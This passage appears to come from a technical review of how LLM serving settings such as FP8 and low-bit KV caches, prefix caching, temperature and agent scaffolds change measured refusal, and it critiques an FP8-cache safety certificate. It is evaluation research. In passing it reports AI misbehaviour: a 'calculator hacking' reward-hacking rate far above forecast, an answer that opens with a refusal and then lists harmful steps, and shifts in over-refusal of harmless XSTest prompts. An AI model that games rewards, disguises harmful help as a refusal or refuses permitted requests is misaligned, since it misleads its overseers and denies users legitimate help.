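The clearest interaction in these appendices involves system prompts, whose effect under a 2-bit cache depended on the model. Adding a system prompt about safety lowered Mistral's conditional flip rate by 35 points but raised Qwen's by 10.5. An operator who strengthens the system prompt to raise a low refusal rate could therefore make the problem worse.

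### Long contexts on Hopper GPUs

An FP8 cache that works on short prompts can fail on long ones, and only on some hardware. *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, by Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, describes such a failure on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, where the model must find one fact in a long text, accuracy at 128,000 tokens was 91% with a 16-bit cache and 13% with an FP8 cache.

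The cause was how the GPU added numbers. In vLLM, turning on the FP8 cache also makes the attention calculation run in FP8. Because attention sums over all earlier tokens, a 128,000-token context requires a sum of 128,000 terms. Hopper's documentation describes the running total as 32-bit, but the hardware keeps it less precisely. The resulting error is small in short contexts but becomes severe in very long ones.

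The developers changed the software to move partial sums regularly into a true 32-bit register, which raised accuracy to 89%. The newer B200 GPU does not have the hardware problem. The failure came from a three-way interaction among cache precision, context length and hardware. An issuer who tested the FP8 cache only on short prompts, and long prompts only with a 16-bit cache, would have missed it.

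The fix slows the processing of long prompts on some models, and operators can switch it off. A certificate for an FP8 cache on Hopper therefore has to specify the vLLM version, whether the fix is on, and a maximum context length.

After the fix, the remaining losses were small but uneven. On another long-context test, Llama 3.3 70B with an FP8 cache kept 97–98% of its 16-bit score. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model kept about 94% with 16-bit weights and about 98% with FP8 weights. This difference may reflect a slight interaction between weight and cache precision, but it could be noise, because scores varied a lot between context lengths.

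None of these tests measured refusal. A safety instruction at the start of a long conversation is also text that the model must find among thousands of tokens, so a failure like this one could plausibly make the instruction less effective. That would need its own test, since a model may refuse a harmful request without being instructed to.

### Weight precision and prefix caching

*Same Request, Different Answer* found that prefix caching changed a model's behaviour more often when its weights were quantized. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 80 multi-step tasks that required calling software tools. The model ran in llama.cpp, a serving program popular for local use, with greedy decoding and one request at a time. The KV cache stayed at 16 bits, so only the weight format and prefix caching varied.

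With prefix caching off, repeated runs were identical down to the probability of every token. The noise floor was therefore zero, and any difference that appeared with prefix caching on came from the caching. The researchers repeated the comparison with the tasks in ten random orders:

| Weight format | Tasks on which caching changed the model's behaviour | Typical change in the top token's lead |
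|---|---:|---:|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 0.028 |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 0.10 |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 0.16 |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 0.14 |

The interaction between 4-bit weights and prefix caching was 45 points, with a 95% interval from 35 to 56. It arose because caching shifted the gap between the top two tokens several times as far with quantized weights as with unquantized ones (last column, in logits). Near-ties between those tokens were hardly more common with quantized weights.

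The researchers traced the effect to the software that handles quantized weights. In a control experiment, they converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit file, which kept the rounded values but made llama.cpp use its 16-bit kernels. Caching then changed behaviour on 33.4% of tasks, about the same as for the original 16-bit model. A different serving program, or a later version of llama.cpp, might therefore show a smaller interaction.

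llama.cpp also keeps a separate store of whole conversations, which is on by default. With this store off, repeating a run with prefix caching changed one of 80 tasks. With it on, 31 of 80 changed, because the server's earlier work affected which saved text it reused. An issuer who listed only "prefix caching: on" would have left out the setting that mattered most for reproducibility.

All these figures measure changes in wording or actions, and correctness was much more stable. On 500 school mathematics problems with 4-bit weights, caching changed the text of 45% of the answers but affected the correctness of only 12 of the 500. The model solved 453 problems without caching and 459 with it. The 90% interval for that gain is about 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points, so the two settings are equivalent within three percentage points on this test.

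The study did not measure refusal, but its results suggest that prefix caching could flip borderline refusals more often in a quantized model. They also suggest that these flips may largely cancel out. An issuer who wants to treat prefix caching as an exact feature should check it with the weight format and kernels that the operator will use.

### Serving software and chat templates

Kadadekar's comparison of serving programs found a 23-point difference in measured safety for Llama 3.2 1B. The programs themselves could have caused this gap, perhaps through their kernels or scheduling, but a difference in chat templates could also have produced it.

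If the programs used different templates, they gave the model different text. The difference in their results would then be a main effect of the template, and it could disappear if the operator used the same template in every program. An issuer can check this by converting each prompt to tokens once and sending the same tokens to both programs. Any difference that remains must come from how the programs run the model.

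Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137* assigns risk levels to 24 deployment configurations by adding the separate effects of quantization and the number of concurrent requests. It acknowledges that no experiment tested whether those effects are independent. The separate experiments have only two models in common, both from the Llama 3.2 family. The report's 18 low-risk ratings are therefore predictions, and an issuer could not include them in a certificate without measuring those configurations.

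### Agent scaffolds and the model

A scaffold is a program that calls a model several times to complete one task. Scaffolds change what the model reads, so they are not serving settings in the sense used here, but operators often add them after the safety test. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared six leading models with and without scaffolds in 60,112 scored evaluations. The four test sets covered social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

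On average across models and tests, the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, within the two-point equivalence margin that Gringras had registered in advance. ReAct has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls and combines the answers.

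The effect of map-reduce differs between models by much more than its average effect. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points, a gap of 35.6 points. An average over those two models alone would show a gain of one point. The equivalence of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold is also an average result, so it does not guarantee that either is harmless for a particular model.

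Gringras traced much of the map-reduce effect to a change in the questions. The tests were mostly multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. The format alone changes the score. On otherwise identical sycophancy questions, models scored 19.6 points higher when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list.

A different scaffold that kept the whole question intact made almost no difference on average. Models gave 772 safe answers to 1,100 multiple-choice questions both with and without it. On the open-ended versions, they gave 843 safe answers without the scaffold and 837 with it. The map-reduce results are therefore good evidence that a scaffold can invalidate a test score by changing the question, but not that dividing up work makes a model less safe in general.

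Gringras also calculated that identifying refusals by keyword, instead of with a judge model, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory results. A judge model can produce a spurious interaction too, if one model's style leads it to misclassify responses under only one scaffold. The study used Claude Opus 4.6 to build much of its testing software, and Gringras recommends that another team repeat the study with software built using a different model.

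### Tested and untested pairs

The table lists the main combinations for which these studies provide direct measurements.

| Settings | Outcome | Evidence of interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Weight precision and temperature | Attack success | From −19.5 to +4.5 points; the positive end may be noise |
| 4-bit cache and model | Refusal | About 89 points between two models |
| 8-bit integer cache and model | Refusal | Changes under two points in all 11 models |
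| 4-bit or 2-bit cache and temperature | Refusal | Flip rates shifted by up to 4.7 points |
| FP8 cache, long context and GPU | Retrieval | A 78-point loss on Hopper before the fix |
| Weight format and prefix caching | Exact wording or actions | 45 points |
| Map-reduce scaffold and model | Sycophancy | 35.6 points |

The 8-bit integer cache seems closest to having no effect, although one of its intervals extends slightly beyond three points. Prefix caching had little net effect on mathematics accuracy, even where it changed the text of nearly half the answers. Batch size had only small effects on refusal in Kadadekar's experiments, but those ran only at temperature 0.

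Several of the large interactions have specific technical causes, such as an imprecise running total or a kernel that handles quantized weights differently. Knowing the two settings' names would not have been enough to predict them. Because the causes are technical, a software update can also remove an interaction, as happened on Hopper, or introduce one.

These studies don't test how some important pairs of settings affect refusal. None measures refusal with weight and cache precision both reduced, although Kübler and colleagues measured accuracy that way. None tests whether prefix caching affects refusal more in a quantized model, whether the same FP8 cache changes refusal differently on two types of GPU, or how batch size and temperature together affect refusal.

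Kadadekar's star study is the closest evidence on refusal for the deployment with an 8-bit cache, 32 requests per batch and a temperature of 0.7, but it did not include that combination.

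## A certificate examined: FP8 key-value cache in small models

Kadadekar's certificate for an FP8 cache in small models is the fullest worked example of certifying a model across serving settings. He self-published it in May 2026. An ICML workshop accepted his related paper on batching, but that paper does not contain the cache certificate.

Under the certificate in Banterhearts, operators serving an instruction-tuned model of one to four billion parameters may switch to an FP8 cache in the E4M3 format without a new safety test. The certificate covers all 18 combinations of batch size (1, 8 or 32), prefix caching (on or off) and temperature (0, 0.7 or 1.0). According to a footnote, Qwen 2.5 models may refuse slightly more harmless requests at temperatures above zero.

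### From one setting to six

Kadadekar began with *Technical Report 145*, dated 8 May, in which he switched three models from a 16-bit to an FP8 cache at temperature zero. He found no significant change in safety, though the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusal rate on 100 AdvBench requests fell by six percentage points. He scored refusals by pattern matching, so scoring errors may explain part of his result.

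The same Qwen model also got 33 fewer of 485 knowledge and science questions right, a loss that chance would rarely produce ($p = 0.002$). Kadadekar then varied context length, batch size and conversation history, but only in the two Llama models, whose safety scores had barely changed. At that point he advised operators to run a paired safety test on their own workload before relying on an FP8 cache.

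About a week later, Kadadekar repeated the comparison on the four public prompt sets. Of 3,537 matched pairs, 27 flipped, 15 of them for the better. He then ran the pilot of his star study, with three models and at most 100 prompts from each set. An expanded run five days later added Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3 mini and used all 450 XSTest prompts, but still about 100 from each of the other three sets. It produced 45,000 answers and 20,754 matched pairs.

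Speculative decoding failed to start in both runs. Chimeraforge first blamed a lack of memory and concluded that the test was infeasible on a 12-gigabyte GPU. *Technical Report — Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6 — Extended Appendices* corrects this, attributing the failure to a command-line argument that vLLM had rejected.

Kadadekar places these studies in a five-layer protocol. Layer 1 checks whether the judges agree. Layer 2 uses quick tests, including one for speculative decoding, to flag risky configurations. Layer 3 checks whether speed measurements still hold when the compiler version changes, so it provides no evidence about refusal. Layer 4 concerns model size. The certificate covers only models of up to four billion parameters because Kadadekar has not tested the FP8 cache in larger ones.

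Layer 5 covers serving settings and rests on the star study. As worded, the pass rule in Banterhearts requires the confidence interval for the pooled odds ratio to exclude 1, so a cache with no detectable effect would fail. This may be a drafting error, but anyone who reuses the protocol should replace the rule with an equivalence test.

### Flips by setting and by model

None of the 8,976 pairs from the three harmful prompt sets flipped. All 133 flips in the expanded run came from the 11,778 XSTest pairs. In 87 of them, the model gave the expected response with the 16-bit cache but not with the FP8 cache. The other 46 went the opposite way.

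The *Extended Appendices* also give the totals with each setting left out in turn, so subtraction shows how many flips each setting contributed. Each row below has about 1,960 XSTest pairs, and each setting differs from the center in only one respect.

| Setting | Flips for the worse | Flips for the better | Net worsening, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Center (batch size 1, no prefix caching, temperature 0) | 12 | 11 | 0.1 |
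| Batch size 8 | 12 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Batch size 32 | 16 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Prefix caching on | 12 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 18 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 17 | 8 | 0.5 |

At the center, the flips are almost evenly balanced. They lean towards worse answers mainly at higher temperatures and larger batch sizes. Kadadekar calls the effect "temperature-amplified" but also reports that no serving setting interacts with the cache. If temperature amplifies the cache's effect, the two interact by definition, so the accurate claim would be that the interaction is small.

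A direct calculation gives that claim some support. Averaged over the five models, the cache's effect on XSTest is 0.6 points worse at temperature 0.7 than at the center, with a 90% interval from about 0.0 to 1.2 if the flips are independent. This interval is well inside a three-point margin.

But the effect differed greatly between models. The two Qwen models had 79 flips for the worse and 20 for the better, the two Llama models had 7 and 15, and Phi-3 had 1 and 11. Because these effects run in opposite directions, the average describes none of the models, as Kadadekar points out.

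The test of the overall direction gives $p = 0.0004$, but it treats all 133 flips as independent. Every prompt ran in six settings on five models, so one unstable prompt could produce several flips. The lean in Qwen is probably real, since it appears in both model sizes, but the evidence for it is weaker than the p-value suggests.

### What zero flips on harmful prompts can show

If the 8,976 harmful pairs were independent, the rule of three would put the true flip rate below about 0.033% with 95% confidence. But they come from only about 300 prompts, each used in 30 pairs (five models times six settings). Counting prompts instead of pairs raises the limit to about 1%. For a service that receives a million harmful requests a month, that would mean up to 10,000 changed answers rather than up to 330.

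The prompts were also easy to refuse. Every model refused all of them with the 16-bit cache, so the results don't show how close any refusal was to failing. In the earlier study of public prompt sets, Llama 3.2 3B refused only 82% of the HarmBench prompts that Kadadekar could score, and HarmBench produced 12 flips across the three models. In the star study, the same model refused all of about 100 HarmBench prompts. The odds are more than a million to one that a random 100 would have included some prompts this model answers. However Kadadekar chose the 100, the selection removed the prompts most likely to reveal a change.

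Banterhearts anticipates the objection that refusal was already at its ceiling and calls this "the design feature, not a confound", because the study looks for any harmful prompt that the model refuses with the 16-bit cache and answers with the FP8 cache. It found none in 8,976 attempts. This is a fair defense of a limited conclusion. If the FP8 cache had destroyed refusal in these models, as a 4-bit cache did in a larger Qwen model, the study would have detected it.

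The reply's claim that more harmful prompts would add almost no information goes too far. Three thousand different prompts without a flip would lower the limit from 1% to 0.1%. Harder prompts would add even more information, and Kadadekar already had some. In his study of speculative decoding, three of the five models responded safely to only 41% to 58% of a set of jailbreak prompts. AdvBench would have been another obvious choice, because the small Qwen model had seemed to refuse less often on it with an FP8 cache. The star study uses neither set.

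### XSTest mixes harmless and harmful prompts

Of the 450 XSTest prompts, 200 are harmful, but Kadadekar describes the flips as a change in over-refusal, and Banterhearts labels the whole set "benign-edge". A flip for the worse could mean that the model refused a harmless question or answered a harmful one, and the flip counts for the expanded run do not separate the two.

Most of the flips were probably over-refusals. In the earlier study, every flip on XSTest involved a harmless prompt, but that study tested three models only at temperature zero and did not include Qwen 2.5 3B or Phi-3. The issuer could separate flips on harmful prompts from flips on harmless ones without generating new answers. If none of the harmful XSTest prompts flipped, the issuer would have about 500 different harmful prompts without a flip and could lower the limit from 1% to about 0.6%.

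If all the flips were over-refusals, the effect on harmless prompts is about twice as large as Kadadekar reports, because only about half of the scored pairs involve harmless prompts. The most affected case is Qwen 2.5 1.5B at temperature 0.7, with ten flips for the worse and one for the better:

| Prompts in the average | Approximate number | Net worsening | 90% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All XSTest prompts scored | 403 | 2.2 points | 0.9 to 3.6 |
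| Harmless XSTest prompts only | 204 | 4.4 points | 1.8 to 7.0 |

The second row is an estimate because the number of harmless prompts comes from the earlier study of the same model. It suggests that over-refusal rose by more than the three-point margin.

Kadadekar's statement that the Qwen effect is below one point depends on the same kind of averaging. The two Qwen models had a net 59 flips for the worse across all settings. That is about 0.7 points if the average includes the three harmful sets, where nothing changed, about 1.2 points on all of XSTest, and about 2.5 points on XSTest's harmless prompts. An operator who wants to know how often the model will wrongly refuse a customer needs the 2.5-point figure.

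The scoring also left out many of the hardest answers to classify. Five models, six settings and 450 prompts should give 13,500 XSTest pairs, but the analysis contains only 11,778. About one pair in eight is missing, compared with about one in 400 for the harmful sets. The likely reason is that the pilot used only two voting judges, so there was no majority when they disagreed. Answers that divide the judges are often partial refusals, where a small change in the model would be most likely to show. The 1,722 missing pairs could change the result, since there are only 133 flips among the rest. A third judge or a human reviewer could settle them.

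### A range of 2.99 points against a limit of three

Kadadekar's main evidence against an interaction is the range of the cache's effects across 120 combinations of model, prompt set and serving setting. The estimates ran from an improvement of 0.76 points to a worsening of 2.23, a range of 2.99 points, which is under his limit of three.

The range has no confidence interval, and it fell below the three-point threshold by less than the effect of a single prompt. One more flip for the worse in the lowest cell would have raised it to about 3.2 points. The range also mixes differences between models with differences between settings, and at this study's flip rate, noise alone would produce a range of roughly two points. The result therefore neither establishes an interaction nor shows that every interaction is below three points.

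The pilot's range was 4.42 points, which exceeded the limit. Chimeraforge attributed this to two outlying cells and still concluded that there was no interaction, because the averages for each setting were close together. When the expanded run produced a range of 2.99 points, Chimeraforge treated this as evidence that the certificate had passed. The paper thus counted the limit when the study passed but not when it failed, and a limit used that way cannot protect anyone.

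The equivalence tests are more informative. In 117 of the 120 combinations, the change was within three points. The other three all involved Qwen 2.5 1.5B on XSTest, at temperature 0.7, temperature 1.0 and batch size 32. Kadadekar used 95% intervals, which are stricter than necessary. With the usual 90% intervals, batch size 32 would pass (0.2 to 2.8 points), but the two higher temperatures would still fail.

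He correctly calls these results inconclusive, but an operator cannot treat an inconclusive result as a pass, and the certificate covers Qwen 2.5 1.5B at both temperatures. Operators can respond to the missing evidence by monitoring over-refusal there, as instructed in the footnote about Qwen, but monitoring cannot supply that evidence in advance.

### Eighteen combinations claimed, six tested

The star study ran six of the 18 combinations that the certificate covers. These were the center and five settings that each differ from it in one respect. Banterhearts extends the certificate to the "Cartesian product" of the tested values, which means every possible combination of them, although nobody ran the other 12.

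Its worked example uses one of the untested combinations. A team wants to run Qwen 2.5 1.5B with an FP8 cache, a batch size of 8, prefix caching on and a temperature of 0.7. Following the instructions, the team checks each value against its own list, finds them all there, and approves the deployment. None of the steps compares the model's refusals under the two caches at that combination of settings. Yet according to the example, the team has "a measured, not assumed, certificate for their exact configuration".

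The prediction may be reasonable. If the effects of batch size, prefix caching and temperature simply add together, the counts in the table above imply a net worsening of about 1.0 point on XSTest, averaged over the five models. The figure for Qwen 2.5 1.5B would probably be higher, since temperature 0.7 alone worsened that model's result by 2.2 points. But this calculation assumes that the cache has no additional effect when several settings change together, which is what the certificate was supposed to establish.

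Kadadekar writes in his synthesis that a safety result at batch size 1, temperature zero and no prefix caching does not transfer to a deployment that changes all three, because the settings may interact. Banterhearts also lists the lack of joint tests among the certificate's limitations. Disclosing this does not solve the problem, because the instruction to operators still approves the untested combinations. An operator who follows the instruction without reading the limitations will believe that someone tested the deployment.

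The claim about speculative decoding has a similar gap. Banterhearts lists speculative decoding among the settings that leave harmful refusals unchanged and cites the 8,976 pairs as evidence, but none of those pairs came from a run that used it. The actual evidence comes from Kadadekar's separate study, which ran at temperature zero and did not vary the cache. In one test, he replaced the draft model with one trained on reversed safety preferences, and all 4,006 answers stayed the same.

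That is reassuring, but theory predicts it at temperature zero, and it provides no evidence about typical acceptance at higher temperatures. Banterhearts rightly advises operators to retest speculative decoding above temperature zero. The same caution should apply to combining speculative decoding with an FP8 cache at any temperature.

### The stated boundaries

Critics point out that production systems use larger GPUs and newer software. Kadadekar replies that the certificate has explicit limits. It applies only to models of one to four billion parameters, vLLM 0.19.1, the E4M3 format and short contexts, and operators have to test again outside those limits. This is his strongest reply, because many safety results are reported with only the model's name, so readers cannot tell which serving settings they cover.

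Some of the certificate's boundaries are still too wide. It applies to a range of model sizes in three families, but Kadadekar tested five models, and the cache's effect differed in direction between families. A sixth model in the same size range could behave like Qwen or like Phi-3, so the certificate should name the five tested models.

The software boundary allows a neighbouring version of vLLM if it passes the protocol's test of reproducible speed. That test cannot show whether refusals stay the same, because a new version could run at about the same speed but alter the FP8 attention calculation that Kübler and colleagues describe.

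The list of boundaries also omits the GPU. Kadadekar ran the FP8 studies on a laptop RTX 4080, but the worked example also permits an A100. He describes the laptop chip's generation as the minimum for FP8, and the A100 belongs to an older generation without FP8 arithmetic. It would have to handle an 8-bit cache differently, so the laptop results do not establish how the model would behave on an A100.

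### A certificate that the data support

A certificate based only on the harmful prompts in the expanded run could read as follows:

For each of five models, replacing the 16-bit key-value cache with an FP8 cache in E4M3 format changes the refusal outcome for fewer than 1% of plainly harmful prompts like those tested, with 95% confidence. The models are Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3B, and Phi-3 mini, all run with 16-bit weights and short prompts in vLLM 0.19.1 on an RTX 4080 laptop GPU. The result applies at batch size 1, temperature 0 and no prefix caching, and also when exactly one of these settings changes: batch size to 8 or 32, temperature to 0.7 or 1.0, or prefix caching to on. It does not apply to borderline harmful prompts, other combinations of these settings, or speculative decoding.

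This version of the certificate does not cover over-refusal. The issuer could attach the XSTest results as a warning about Qwen, but could not simply certify every case except the ones that failed, because it would be choosing the exceptions from the same data it used to certify the rest.

Testing the wider claim would take about two and a half days on the same laptop. The 12 missing combinations, run with both caches, all five models and the same prompts, would require 90,000 answers, and the expanded run took 28.7 hours for 45,000, including scoring. The new runs would include the combination in the worked example and would reveal any large joint effect, but 450 XSTest prompts would still be too few to rule out small ones.

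The tests also need a wider range of harmful prompts. The most useful additions would be AdvBench, the full HarmBench set and the jailbreak prompts from the speculative-decoding study, with results reported separately for each.

For over-refusal, he should first separate the existing XSTest results and resolve the pairs the judges disagreed on. He would then need at least 500 harmless prompts, twice as many as XSTest contains, to establish equivalence within three points for Qwen 2.5 1.5B at temperature 0.7, even if the cache had no real effect. The current estimate is 4.4 points, so a larger test might well show that this model does not qualify at that temperature.

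Each setting also needs a second run with the 16-bit cache, because the expanded run collected only one answer per prompt for each cache and setting. Without a repeat, nobody can tell how many of the flips would have occurred even if the cache had stayed the same, especially above temperature zero. Finally, speculative decoding needs to be tested with the FP8 cache at all three temperatures, under the acceptance rule the operator plans to use.

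## Deciding when a setting can skip retesting, and what reopens the question

An operator who holds a certificate will eventually want to run the model in a setting the certificate does not mention, and the issuer must then decide whether the existing evidence covers it. Writing out the proposed setting in full next to the reference setting helps the issuer see every difference and look for the strongest available evidence about those differences. In this table, $U$ is the upper bound on the unsafe rate at the reference setting and $L$ is the certified limit.

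| Evidence about the proposed setting | What it adds to $U$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The output is identical, by design and in a check | Nothing | Skip the retest |
| A proof limits how far the output can change | The proven limit | Skip if the total is at most $L$ |
| This exact combination passed a matched-pair test | The upper confidence limit on the rise | Skip if the total is at most $L$ |
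| Tests cover each change and the interactions between them | The sum of the upper limits | Skip if the total is at most $L$ |
| None of these | Unknown | Retest |

Different changes can rely on different evidence. If a proposal changes both batch size and temperature, identical output at the old and new batch sizes may leave only temperature to test. The evidence must also cover the safety property in question, so a combination of settings that passed on plainly harmful requests may still need a test for over-refusal.

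A retest usually means running matched pairs at the reference setting and at the complete new setting. If the weights change, the issuer has to repeat the full safety evaluation, because the reference result no longer describes the model.

### Three proposed changes

Suppose a certificate covers batch sizes of 1, 8 and 32, and the operator wants to use 16. With ordinary kernels, the operator must retest, because the result at 16 may not fall between the results at 8 and 32. With batch-invariant kernels, the output should be identical and the operator can skip the retest, provided the kernels support this model and GPU and stay on in production.

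The reference evaluation must also have used those kernels. Switching them on changes the order of addition, which can itself change answers, so an operator who enables them only for the new batch size has changed two things. To check the claim, the issuer compares texts word for word at low and high load. If the server has an 8-bit cache, the comparison should be with a certified setting that has the same cache. The new batch size then inherits that setting's result.

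Suppose an operator runs Llama 3.2 3B with an FP8 cache, one request at a time and at temperature 0, and wants to raise the temperature to 0.7. Sampling changes the output, and no existing proof limits the change tightly enough to justify skipping a retest. Kadadekar tested this combination, and his data support skipping a retest for plainly harmful prompts like the ones he used, but not for borderline ones. If the operator also wants 32 requests per batch, or wants a temperature of 1.2 instead, no tested combination matches, and whether the operator can skip a retest depends on whether interaction tests can make up for the missing data.

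Separate tests of each setting and their interactions probably can't clear a combination if the limit is strict. With the earlier limit of 2% and reference bound of 0.57%, 1.43 percentage points remain. Suppose tests show that the cache alone adds at most 0.4 points, the temperature alone at most 0.5, and their interaction at most 1.0. Added to the reference bound, these bring the total to 2.47%, which exceeds the limit even without counting batch size. To fit the limit, the interaction test would need a margin of about half a point, which takes roughly 12,000 prompts in each of four cells. For a single deployment, comparing the complete combination directly with the reference takes far fewer prompts, about 600 at two settings if 2% of prompts flip, or about 1,500 if sampling raises the flip rate to 5%.

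The last proposal is to replace vLLM 0.19.1 with the next version. Even a minor version change can alter behaviour substantially. Kadadekar kept the GPU and model the same and changed only the minor version of Triton, a compiler that produces GPU kernels. Before the change, compiling the model cut prompt processing time by 63%, but afterwards it made no useful difference. The change also eliminated an 80% crash rate in one mode. These results concern speed and reliability and aren't direct evidence about refusal, but they show why an issuer should not approve a minor update without review.

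The issuer can keep the old version installed, send identical token sequences to both versions with batch-invariant kernels on, and compare the output texts. Batch invariance does not guarantee that two versions will agree, so matching texts are only statistical evidence. If the texts match on all of 3,400 prompts, the issuer can conclude without a judge, and with 95% confidence, that no safety rate for similar prompts differs between the versions by more than 0.09 percentage points. If many texts differ, the issuer has to score them in pairs, with one text from each version.

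A looser check compares outcomes instead of texts. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing deployed language models, defines drift between consecutive versions as the share of requests whose outcome type changes, for example from answering to abstaining:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ selects for request $x$. According to the paper, this statistic misses changes in content when the outcome type stays the same. For example, two versions might both answer a dangerous question, one vaguely and the other with usable instructions. For a certificate, the statistic should always use the original reference as the earlier version.

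### Predicting drift from past measurements

An issuer that could predict the effect of a new setting could skip many of these tests. *DriftBench* (Vitale, 2026) collected 236,985 prompt-response pairs from 105 configurations, which combined five models, four GPU types, three serving programs and three precisions. It used these pairs to build the Portability Risk Index, which predicts how much a model's results will drift in a configuration outside that data.

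To test the index, Vitale held out one GPU type, precision, serving program or model and compared the predictions with the measurements, using

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a measured value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The index scored 0.909 for an unseen GPU (Nvidia's B200), 0.763 for an unseen precision (4-bit FP4), 0.479 for an unseen serving program (SGLang) and only 0.118 for an unseen model (Qwen). Vitale concludes that operators can predict the effects of new hardware or precision but must measure again after changing the software or the model.

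The advice about software and models is sound, but the advice about hardware is riskier, because a high $R^2$ can come from differences in stability between tasks. In Vitale's data, results flipped on 16.74% of mathematics prompts, 7.97% of safety prompts, 1.55% of long-context prompts and 0.09% of coding prompts. Suppose the flip rate for each kind of task varies between configurations with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A predictor that used only the kind of task, and not the GPU, would have an $R^2$ of about 0.91 across these four, but its typical error of two points would be larger than the 1.43 points available in the example above.

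The index seems to work partly this way. Hardware contributes less than 0.3% of its predictive importance, which Vitale takes as the reason it generalizes so well to new GPUs. It could also mean that the index has learned little about GPUs and would predict well only until one behaved unusually, as Hopper chips did with FP8 caches and long contexts.

In Vitale's own case study, a stable average hid many changes in safety. A proposed upgrade moved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 16-bit precision on an H100 to FP8 on a B200. Throughput rose by 31%, and perplexity stayed stable. But the safety rating of the model's answer changed on 124 of 520 safety prompts, 65 from safe to unsafe and 59 from unsafe to safe. In one case, the new answer still opened by declining to give information on illegal activities, then listed five steps for doing what the user had asked. A scoring rule that checked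 only the opening words would have missed the change.

Vitale blocked the upgrade because nearly a quarter of the prompts were unstable, although the net rise in unsafe answers was only 1.15 points. An equivalence test would also have blocked it. With so many answers flipping, the 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 4.7, so we can't rule out a rise of more than three points.

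### Good forecasts can miss a rare failure

Accuracy across many behaviours is weak evidence of accuracy on any single rare one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. This method is far more direct than predicting from a list of settings, because it involves running the new model.

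The forecasts were good overall. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But for GPT-5.4, the team predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Calculator hacking is a kind of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training rewards it. An issuer who relied on this forecast and set a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have passed a model whose actual rate was more than three times the limit.

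For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and production environments, and less from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect copy of the production environment would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold. That supports running safety comparisons on the production software, with the same tools and sampling code, even when a simpler test server is available.

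### Looking for damage inside the model

A different shortcut is to examine the model's internal signals without generating any answers. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026) tried this on 11 versions of six models, each with weights compressed to 4 bits by AWQ or GPTQ. It called a version dangerous if refusal fell by at least 10 points while ordinary quality fell by no more than two. Its four probes asked whether compression

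- made the model less certain about its first token, as measured by entropy;
- changed the model's confidence in its most likely first token;
- rotated the "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts;
- damaged "safety neurons", the 5% whose activity differs most between those prompts, more than other neurons.

None of these measures reliably identified the dangerous versions. In Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ reduced refusal by 62 points and GPTQ by 68, but AWQ made the model slightly less certain about its first token, while GPTQ made it much more certain. An issuer who treated confidence as a sign of safety would have approved the GPTQ version, the worse of the two. The refusal direction barely rotated in any version, and compression damaged safety neurons about 1.4 times as much as other neurons whether or not the model failed.

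The negative result is weaker than Banterhearts suggests because it rests on only 11 versions. The correlation between the entropy change and the report's own measure of unstable refusals was 0.08, but a 95% interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.65, so a useful relationship could exist. The report is also inconsistent about how many versions were dangerous. Its main table marks nine, but its group averages fit a split of seven dangerous and four not.

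The statistics for safety neurons are also misleading. The report gives a p-value of 0.98 and concludes that damage to these neurons does not separate the groups. That p-value matches a one-sided test of whether the dangerous versions had more damage than the others, but they had less (1.34 times the error of ordinary neurons, against 1.50). Testing in the other direction gives 0.036, the same value that the report treats as significant for the strength of the refusal direction. If the versions are grouped as in the main table, neither result is significant. There is too little data to support a probe or to rule one out.

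Cache settings may have more predictable effects on safety than weight settings. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, attributes the loss of refusals under low-precision caches to a single internal property, the overlap between the channels that carry refusal and those with large values. But the 20-prompt cache diagnostic counts lost refusals, so it still depends on observing the model's behaviour. An issuer can reasonably use internal signals or a drift index to choose which settings to test first, but none of this evidence would justify leaving a setting untested.

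### Recording what was tested

A certificate is useful only if people can tell whether it covers a given server. The issuer therefore needs to record every serving choice that can change the model's answers.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of the weight files, which changes if any part of them changes |
| Precision | Formats of the weights, cache and attention arithmetic, with scaling factors |
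| Input text | Chat template, system prompt and tokenizer |
| Decoding | Temperature, other sampling rules and token limit; the draft model and acceptance rule, if any |
| Software | Version, code commit, launch arguments and compiler version |
| Kernels | Attention routine, and whether batch-invariant mode is on |
| Hardware | GPU type, and how many GPUs share the model |
| Load and caching | Batch limit, caching features and maximum context length |
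| Routing | Hosts and server pools that may answer, and any filters around the model |

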